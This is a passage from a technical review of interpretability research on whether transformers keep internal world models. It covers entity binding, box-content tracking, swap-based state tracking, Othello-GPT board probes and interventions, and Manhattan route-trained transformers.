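*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups. Position still determined the answer near the start and end of a list, but it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. There the models relied more on two other kinds of information. To separate them, the researchers patched the final token from a source text into a base text that paired the same people and foods differently. In one base text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question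 is about Ann.

| Information in the patch | Resulting answer in the base text |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | Jam |
| The person in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |

A pointer from an answer to itself helps because attention can't look ahead. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't work out who loves tea by searching for "tea" there. It must first get a pointer to Tim from somewhere else.

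Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three kinds of information in one formula. The score for the answer at place i is

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = q] + w₃ · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, the place indicated by the positional information, and it is wider when p is near the middle of the list. The word in the question indicates place q, and the pointer to the answer indicates place r. Each bracket equals 1 if the places in it match and 0 otherwise. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the model's actual probabilities. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every answer the same probability. The same mixture appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

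These mechanisms solve the binding problem reasonably well, but they look more like an index to the text than a picture of the scene. An index works as long as some sentence contains the answer and no later sentence changes it.

### When the contents of the boxes change

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added sentences that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and ran some tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 2B. They compared four hypotheses, two about what the model does as it reads and two about what it does at the last token before the answer.

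| Hypothesis | What probes at the last token should find |
|---|---|
| The model updates every box as it reads | The contents of all the boxes |
| The model gathers the contents of one box when the question names it | The contents of that box only |
| The model applies the changes in order, layer by layer | Earlier contents in earlier layers, final contents in later ones |
| The model combines the changes in parallel | Earlier and final contents at about the same layers |

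To test whether the model keeps a picture of the whole scene, Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 100 objects to predict which of the seven boxes it was in, or that it was absent. For objects mentioned in the text, accuracy in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Probes that only predicted whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the last token carried information about the whole text, but that information was not organised by box.

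The probes for earlier contents supported the parallel hypothesis. If a box had changed three times, its contents after the first change were no easier to decode from early layers than its contents after the last. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the relevant objects all at once when the text specifies which box the question is about, rather than updating the scene as it reads or across its layers.

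This is good evidence against a complete picture at the last token, but weaker evidence against a picture spread over the text, with each box's contents stored where the text last mentions that box. Tang and colleagues tested for the second kind with probes at the box labels in CodeLlama-13B. The probes found only 29% of the objects that were in a box, and only 13% of the objects they placed in a box were really there. But Tang and colleagues trained these probes on the last layer alone, whereas Prakash and colleagues had found the tags for people, containers and drinks in the middle layers of a similar kind of model.

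CodeLlama-13B was also bad at the task. In the prompt format used for most experiments, it listed a non-empty box's contents correctly in at most 29% of cases, and in 2% after seven changes to the box. One wouldn't expect a model that usually gets the answer wrong to have an accurate picture, but the probes for earlier contents used only examples that the model had answered correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B, which did much better on the task, showed the same pattern.

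### A tag for removed objects

Models handle an object added to a box much as they handle the objects listed originally. Tang and colleagues found four groups of heads with the same roles as in Llama-7B, and the same directions in activation space encoded the positions of original and added objects. But CodeLlama-13B often named either the original objects or the added one, and rarely both. A model that retrieves phrases would be more likely to make this mistake than one that keeps a picture of the box.

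Removal requires a different mechanism, because the model has to avoid naming an object that the text mentions. The model seems to mark the object with a "remove" tag, which lowers its rank among the possible answers. Probes could read this tag both at the object's name and at the box label in the sentence about the removal. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the name, the model went back to listing the removed object. Erasing it at the label didn't have this effect, so the model apparently doesn't use the copy tied to a particular box.

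If this is right, the model removes the object from the whole story instead of from one box. Most benchmark questions can't reveal the difference, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of story in which this difference matters and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
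| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

A mechanism is much more convincing when it predicts new failures than when it explains known ones. Erasing the tag also restored the missing object in 59–74% of the failures involving the hat or the pills. The hat is the least persuasive case, because a careful reader might conclude that the text named the wrong box. The pills are a clearer test, since anyone who pictured two boxes with a pill in each would still see one pill after removing the other. In the peach case, the larger model almost always handled the return of a removed object correctly, which suggests that it isn't limited to a tag that applies everywhere.

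### Decoders that do the tracking themselves

Linear probes can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. A stronger decoder might recover it, but Liu (2026) shows how this can go wrong in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*. Liu used simple stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and goes to the garden, the football is in the garden, though no sentence says so. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time.

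Liu then built a decoder that predicts where each person is and who is holding each object, learns when these facts change from one sentence to the next, and applies a fixed rule:

object's location now = holder's location now, if someone is holding it; otherwise its previous location

Accuracy rose to 98.1%, but the same decoder reached 98.5% when Liu replaced the model's activations with the input vectors for the words of each sentence, before the model had processed them. Evidently the decoder itself was tracking the football. This is an extreme case of the problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address.

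Liu's control doesn't show that language models lack an updated picture of a described scene, and other probing results give more support to the idea that they have one. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, in which linear probes could both identify and change a model's representations of the states of things described in a text. The next section discusses similar evidence from a network trained on the board game Othello.

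### Swapping cups

The box stories may make it too easy for a model to answer without keeping an updated picture. "Put the watch in Box 1" includes both the object and the box, so attention can retrieve the answer from the text. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models didn't track changes in order. Swaps are harder because the text doesn't specify which objects are moving.

Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and someone makes four swaps. Stepwise updating computes the new order after each swap. A parallel method can first combine consecutive swaps, without using the position of any cup.

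| Places swapped | Stepwise order | First parallel round | Second parallel round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C | | |
| 2 and 3 | B C A | Swaps 1–2 together move the first cup to the end | |
| 1 and 3 | A C B | | |
| 1 and 2 | C A B | Swaps 3–4 together move the first cup to the end | All four move the first two cups to the end |

The combined move turns A B C into C A B, as the stepwise method does. Stepwise updating needs four steps, while the parallel method needs two rounds. For 100 swaps, they need 100 steps and 7 rounds, because each round doubles the length of the runs of swaps that the model has combined. Counting the swaps is also a useful shortcut that rules out half the answers, because only three of the six possible orders (A B C, B C A and C A B) can occur after an even number of swaps.

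Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Most experiments started from a small pretrained language model with 160 million parameters. The researchers worked out in advance what probing and patching should show for each possible method. In the parallel method, for example, the number of earlier positions that the final answer depends on should shrink exponentially from each layer to the next. The results matched the parallel method in some models and a combination of the even–odd shortcut and the parallel method in others. Li and colleagues found no evidence of stepwise updating.

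Models that used the parallel method alone usually generalised better, but both kinds failed on sequences much longer than those in training. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. Li and colleagues caution that matching the expected results is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a given method.

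Li and colleagues trained these models, unlike CodeLlama, to output the order of the objects after every move, so by the last layers the activations at each position contain an up-to-date picture. The models don't calculate it from the picture at the previous position. Most of the intermediate activations seem to represent the effect of a run of moves rather than an arrangement of objects. A network can therefore have an accurate picture at every point in a text without updating it step by step, and someone looking only for stepwise updating would miss it.

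Such methods are common in theory and in small networks. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states according to their input. It showed that transformers can compute the result of a long series of moves with far fewer layers than moves, and that ordinary training finds these solutions.

### Fixed depth and written steps

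A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, which limits what it can work out before it writes anything. For three cups, a fixed number of layers is enough in theory for any number of swaps. Every order of three cups is a rotation, possibly followed by one swap, so the model only needs to keep two running counts. For five or more cups, no transformer of fixed depth can handle sequences of every length, under the standard assumption in complexity theory that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The depth has to grow with the logarithm of the number of swaps, as in the parallel method.

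This limit probably matters less in practice than it seems. If each parallel round took four layers, 80 layers would allow 20 rounds, enough to track about a million swaps. Real models fail after far fewer swaps, so the main problem seems to be that training doesn't find solutions the architecture allows.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty. In programming terms, they are setting a variable once, replacing its value, calculating a new value from the old one, and swapping values with another variable. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, didn't fully learn swapping even at those lengths. Li and colleagues' models did better with sequences of 100, perhaps because they had to give the correct state after every move.

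Recurrent networks are better suited to updating because they carry a state that they revise at each token. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that an extended version of one such design learned to combine rearrangements with a single layer. In StateBench, recurrent models learned the swapping task at the lengths used in training, and the best version stayed accurate on sequences about ten times longer. However, a 7-billion-parameter model that combined recurrent layers with attention scored no better than chance on swaps after training on ordinary text, so an architecture that can keep an updated state doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so from text.

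A transformer can also get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps. After the first swap, it writes "B A C", then reads this back to apply the second swap, and so on. Each step needs only a few layers, and the number of steps depends on how much the model can write. Tang and colleagues note that several theoretical studies support this. They also suggest that writing helps with boxes because the tags at box labels become harder to read as the list of changes grows, and written steps shorten the stretch of text over which a tag has to last. The model then keeps its updated picture of the scene in the text rather than in its activations.

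### Familiar words in new places

In the examples so far, the text changed the facts while the words kept their usual meanings. A text can also create new relationships between familiar words. Suppose an experimenter assigns unrelated words to the squares of a grid, then lists the words along a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The model receives only this list and has not previously learned that, for example, "city" is next to "wing".

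*ICLR* (2025), whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations", found that with enough of this text, a model's vectors for the words suddenly rearrange themselves to match the connections between the squares. The study measured this with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy, which is lower when words on neighbouring squares have similar vectors:

E = Σ |h(i) − h(j)|², summed over all pairs of neighbours i and j

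When the words already had an order, such as the days of the week, the new structure appeared but did not override the old one. This is the closest example so far of the temporary frame for an invented vehicle described in the first section.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a structure for anything else. They reproduced the effect in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using both grids and lines of words. The models reliably chose a neighbouring word when they continued the walk immediately, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. Their vectors matched the grid equally well in both cases.

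In a harder task, the models saw pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the easiest grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so these models could often work out the rule. The words' vectors also matched the grid less closely in the example pairs than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models represent the new structure but mostly can't use it in a different task.

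This is a serious problem for treating the grid as an internal map. A person who had learned a building's layout by walking around it could usually say which room was two doors down. In the new tasks, the grid mostly seems to fail Williams's condition of causal sensitivity.

### How much applies to current models

Order tags and lookbacks seem the most likely of this section's mechanisms to carry over to the strongest current models. Researchers have found them in several model families, and Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The tag that removes an object from the whole story is less likely to carry over unchanged, because the two Llama-based models behaved so differently when the peach came back.

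Performance on ordinary stories is no longer a good guide to whether a model keeps an updated picture of a scene. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that the ability appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and is better than people's in naturalistic narratives. A model could reach that level with retrieval alone if the narratives usually name the things that change.

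On StateBench, a harder test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well at tracking values that a program sets once or replaces. On calculations and swaps, they fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These models can reason in writing, so the results don't show what they can track without doing so. Failure on such long inputs also doesn't mean that they had no picture of the scene on shorter ones. Lepori and colleagues likewise found that the best reasoning models could use a structure learned from the prompt, but not reliably.

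There is also some evidence that newer models can work through steps in order without writing them down. In Gurnee and colleagues' test of silent arithmetic, the intermediate result appeared in earlier layers than the answer. Tang and colleagues looked for this kind of sequence in the box stories and didn't find it. The arithmetic is hard to do without the intermediate result, but a model can answer most box questions without knowing what was in the box two sentences earlier. A fairer test of a current model would use a short series of swaps, forbid written steps, and check whether the intermediate orders appear in successive layers.

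## Whether a readable internal map is a working model: Othello and Manhattan

If a story puts a watch in Box 1, the text contains the answer to a later question about the watch. The record of an Othello game lists only the square where a player put each new disc, though that move may also have changed the colour of discs on several other squares. Keeping track of the board is therefore more useful for predicting the next move than keeping track of the boxes is for answering the question. Researchers can also calculate the true board after every move and compare it with the network's activations.

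When a probe recovers the board, it shows that the board is readable from the network's activations. People often then say that the network has a world model, which can also mean that it uses the board to predict moves, or that it computes the board by general rules rather than many special cases. The probe's result doesn't establish either of these. A vehicle's size was readable in the garage network, for example, but the network didn't use it. A network could also use an accurate board that it computes from special cases, and then fail in a position that none of them covers.

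### Reading and changing the board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row holds a black disc followed by two white ones, Black can play on the next square and turn both white discs black.

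Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can move had its own token. Training began from random weights, so the network had no built-in information about which squares are adjacent, such as C4 and B4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-play version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

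To check whether the network had memorised whole games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe never got below 25% on the untrained network, so the probe's own capacity can't explain its success.

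The probe also gave them a way to change the board. Starting from an activation x, they repeatedly took a small step that made the probe's reading closer to a new board B′, which differed from the original in one square:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′) / ∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

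The results on unreachable boards are the most convincing evidence here, because no training game can have contained such a board. So the network must respond to the individual squares and not just recognise familiar positions.

### Mine, yours or empty

The need for a nonlinear probe turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the standpoint of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75% with the old ones.

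A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when

m · t = 1

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so if the network stores m, the probe will do badly on "black" even though the information is there. "Mine" is more useful than "black" for predicting both players' moves, although people who watch a game tend to think in terms of black and white.

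Editing the board became much simpler with the right labels. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they used the direction for "empty" to erase a disc, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

The network doesn't rely on its internal board for everything, though. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which shouldn't happen if the network always works out the whole board first. When few empty squares are left, most are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network combines the board with shortcuts.

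Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks of different sizes on Othello. A one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the full-size, eight-layer network. But the one-layer network apparently did not use that board to choose its moves. In the eight-layer network, edits to the board representation worked best in the middle layers. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was still 99.5% accurate, presumably because earlier layers had already used the board information.

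Related work on poker so far supports only the first of the three claims. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small transformer on more than two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe did so with about 80%. A probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning, which depends on hidden cards, correlated at 0.59 with the simulated values.

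Both kinds of information were clearest in the earliest layers, where activations are closest to the input. Since the visible cards determine the type of hand, the nonlinear probe may have done much of the computation itself, as Liu's decoder did with the football. The chance of winning is more interesting because a network that estimated it would be representing uncertainty rather than a definite state. To show that the network uses such an estimate, researchers would have to change the estimate and see whether the player bets differently.

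### A rule or a thousand rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but not how it computes that board. In 2024, researchers in a training programme led by Nanda argued that it uses many independent local rules. One of these, in the first two layers, applies when a player moves to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the same owner. The rule ignores the colours of those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error.

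The researchers also found local rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, and 610 neurons each detected arrangements for one particular move almost perfectly. Neurons in three layers covered about three quarters of the arrangements. Turning off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is a useful clue because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game. The researchers couldn't rule out a single concise algorithm alongside these rules.

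*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the method fits a decision tree for each neuron that predicts its activity from the board, then turns the tree into a logical rule. The neurons that check for trapped discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

This is good evidence that the network contains local rules. It is weaker evidence against a general algorithm, because an algorithm that runs in parallel can look like a collection of local rules. Consider the general rule for legal moves: an empty square is legal if, in some direction, the next one or more squares hold the opponent's discs and the square after those holds the player's own. This sentence generates every one of the arrangements. Each of the four horizontal and vertical directions contributes 168, and each of the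 four diagonal directions contributes 91:

4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036

An ordinary program could check them one after another in a loop, but a transformer has to check them in parallel within a few layers. Someone examining its neurons would see many separate checks either way.

Othello-GPT also can't update the board after every move, because its eight layers allow only about eight updates in a row and a game can have 60 moves. Rules that are usually right, with corrections in later layers, may be close to the best this architecture can do.

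A better test would use an arrangement of discs that never appeared in training. An experimenter could remove from the training data every game in which a certain line of discs makes a move to C4 legal, then check whether the trained network still predicts the move when that line appears. It should if it learned a rule shared between squares, but not if it relies on a separate detector for C4, which would have had no examples to learn from. The games that Li and colleagues held back don't provide this test, because the same local arrangements occur after other openings. The network would probably fail the new test, since the known detectors are mostly specific to one square.

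Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate counts only the top prediction. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three types of violation: a move to an occupied square, a move that traps nothing and a move that would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They leave open whether the network uses any of this information.

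### Seven more models and a different kind of game

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to much larger models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. This is puzzling, because a network that updated its internal board the same way after every move, including its own, should predict the second move about as accurately as the first.

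Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the results were. Scores ranged from 69% to 97%. This seems to be weaker support for an internal board than the earlier studies provide, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. Two models that had learned the same shortcuts would also match, and the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral reached 97% similarity on random games when both still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time. The study does show that more than one architecture can successfully predict Othello moves.

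The training games may matter more than the choice of model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT on pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and so should allow the same legal moves. The version trained on random play usually treated the two openings alike, while the version trained on championship games usually did not. When the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the random-play version continued almost perfectly and the championship version failed at once. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after a bad one.

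### Manhattan from the outside

Vafa and colleagues' main example was transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They represented the borough's streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variations in traffic, and some from random walks that ended at the destination.

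The transformers almost always predicted a legal next move, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the grid, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

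They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The compression test checks whether the network also accepts the same continuations after both. If the routes end in different places, some continuation is legal after one but not the other, and the distinction test checks whether the continuations the network accepts differ in the same way.

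| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variations | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Their map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They also tested detours. When they forced the random-walk network to take its least likely legal move 75% of the time, only 51% of its routes remained valid. For the network trained on shortest routes, detours on 10% of moves reduced valid routes from 99% to 6%. Vafa and colleagues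 concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

### Manhattan from the inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction for each intersection:

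u(v) = average of h at intersection v − average of h at all intersections

To find the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average activation was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

The network also uses these directions. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that were both one move from a destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at X, they changed the activation to

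h′ = h + 1.5 · u(T) − 1.5 · u(X)

In 93% of 200 such cases, the network then made the move that would have been correct from T. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead.

A map has to show which streets connect its intersections, as well as the intersections themselves. To test for streets, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise average activation, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This test is closer than the first edit to what Williams calls causal sensitivity, because it tests a relation between two internal states and not just the effect of one.

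A separate linear probe for each of the eight moves predicted the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time, even from intersections left out of the probe's training. So a move such as "north" seems to change the network's representation in a similar way in many parts of the city. This is some evidence of a general rule, although the network itself had trained on all of these streets.

The network uses two further mechanisms to plot a route from the map. It estimates its current position largely from its estimates at recent moves. When Beckmann and colleagues removed these earlier estimates on rides of 27–34 moves, the accuracy of the position reading fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Restoring the last six raised it to 91.7%. This process is closer to keeping an updated picture of the situation than anything in the box stories.

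The other mechanism is a goal compass, a pair of directions that encode which way the destination lies. When the researchers set the compass to a different bearing, the taxi followed it with a median error of about 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

### How overlapping directions cause illegal moves

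To draw their map, Vafa and colleagues asked the model for unusually long trips. The typical destination was 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data, and 8.5% of these trips included an illegal move.

Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to the way the network stores its intersections. It has 4,516 intersection directions, but 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, when directions with no overlap would be 90 degrees apart. Errors then arise in four steps:

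1. When a ride is already long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection becomes weak. Training almost never included such situations.
2. Other activity in the same dimensions, which acts as noise, increases as the ride goes on.
3. With a weak signal, noise can make the direction of a wrong intersection more active than the right one.
4. The wrong direction raises the probability of moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, and some of these are illegal where the taxi really is.

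A simplified calculation shows why a weak signal matters. Suppose that the signal along the right direction has strength w, and that a wrong direction overlaps with it by c, the cosine of the angle between them. The wrong direction automatically receives a signal of c · w, so the right one leads by

w − c · w = w · (1 − c)

| Signal strength | Lead over a close direction (c = 0.65) | Lead over a more distant one (c = 0.38) |
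|---|---|---|
| 500 | 175 | 310 |
| 360 | 126 | 223 |
| 244 | 85 | 151 |

The noise along any one direction is typically about 50 to 90, but with thousands of directions, a few will receive several times as much. At a strength of 500, only the closest neighbours are within its reach. At 244, many others are too. (Beckmann and colleagues report median strengths of 360 for harmless mistakes and 244 for one type of harmful mistake, with overlaps of 0.65 and 0.38.)

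Many mistakes are harmless because of how training arranged the directions. The intersections form 104 groups according to which moves are legal there, and 91% of the directions are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses a corner where the taxi can go only north or east with another such corner across town, its next move will still be legal. The estimates from recent moves can then correct the position before the mistake does any damage. In the typical harmless mistake, the two intersections had the same legal moves, while in the harmful type they shared only a third of them.

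Overlap explains some of the errors better than others. In 25% of the illegal moves, a wrong but overlapping direction had become the strongest. In another 24%, the right direction was still the strongest, but wrong ones also influenced the move. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the strongest competitor barely overlapped with the right direction, so general noise is a better explanation than superposition. Another 16% came late in rides, when a signal to abandon the ride was active, and most of the rest were very improbable moves sampled by chance.

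The repairs support the broader claim that the network loses track of its position on the map. Removing the noise from the position dimensions reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63–90%, depending on the type of error. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of stress-test rides with no illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%.

### What the failures and the map can establish

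Vafa and colleagues seem to have been wrong to infer from the random-walk network's failures that it lacked a coherent map. Even the failures on the compression test, which looks like a direct check on whether two routes lead to the same internal state, arose in the continuations after the routes had ended. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and could read the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes every time. Each pair had to pass on 30 continuations, and a single rejected move was enough to fail. For the most distant destinations, the continuations had about 85 moves each, or roughly 2,500 in total. With the routes held fixed, moving the destination from a few moves away to more than 60 lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

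The test can also score a network too highly, because the network can predict the same wrong continuations for two routes. Early in training, one network scored 0.40 on compression even though only 1.8% of its stress-test rides were free of illegal moves.

The control with random errors is harder to dismiss, because it was meant to rule out the explanation that the network had a good map but made occasional mistakes. But the control spread its errors evenly, whereas more than half of the network's illegal moves occurred in the rare situations where a long ride was still far from its destination. Clustered errors could distort a reconstructed map in ways that evenly spread ones don't.

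Vafa and colleagues were much closer to right about the two transformers trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues' method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and their street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. All three transformers behaved as if they had a bad map, but only these two had one. Failing a test like this is a good reason to suspect that a transformer lacks a working model, but confirming it requires examining the transformer's internals.

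The reverse inference, from a decoded map to a working one, is also unreliable. In a separate experiment on the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to change the taxi's position in the network's internal representation, the network responded correctly in 20.5% of cases. Cruder averaged directions were less accurate at identifying the position, at 53.9%, but changed the network's moves more often, in 35.5% of cases.

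Even in the random-walk network, some of the readable structure may be unused. A linear map could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly from its direction, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses these coordinates. When the network was constantly given the right position, 28% of detour rides still failed, so losing track of position can't be the only cause of failure. Two smaller random-walk networks, whose intersections were just as readable, lost track of position less often and made fewer illegal moves, possibly because they had trained for longer.

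There is good evidence that this network's map is readable and that the network uses it. The map is also reliable on trips like those in training. Whether it follows general rules is a less natural question for a street map than for Othello, because no rule predicts where Manhattan's one-way streets are. Any network has to learn most of them one at a time.

### One city and one board

That also limits what we can learn about frames from the taxi network. Barsalou's frame for cars draws on many cars, but the taxi network was trained on only one city. Someone with a frame for cities who arrives in Boston already expects junctions, one-way streets and dead ends, and needs to learn only the details. The closest thing the taxi network has to such a frame is its grouping of intersections by legal moves, which resembles a set of junction types. In one random-walk network that Beckmann and colleagues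 followed through training, these groups formed before the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart. But there is no evidence that the network could assign a junction in a new city to one of these groups.

Othello-GPT has a better claim to something like a frame, because every game fills the same 64 squares differently. The squares work as slots, and "mine", "yours" and "empty" are their possible values. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the network's code for the board has this structure. A linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each combination of square and value. Lee and colleagues could recover them from a vector for each square, a vector for each value, and a matrix B that binds the two:

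direction(C4 is mine) = B · (vector for C4 ⊗ vector for "mine")

The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. A collection of unrelated directions would not factor this way. This is the clearest case so far of slots, values and binding in one network. Links between the values are harder to find, and the successful edits to unreachable boards suggest the network imposes few of them.

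But all of Othello-GPT's games have the same rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on ordinary Othello and a variant at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the conditions for a legal move are different. The network mostly used one internal board for both games. Directions fitted on ordinary Othello changed the internal board in the variant almost as well as directions fitted on the variant itself.

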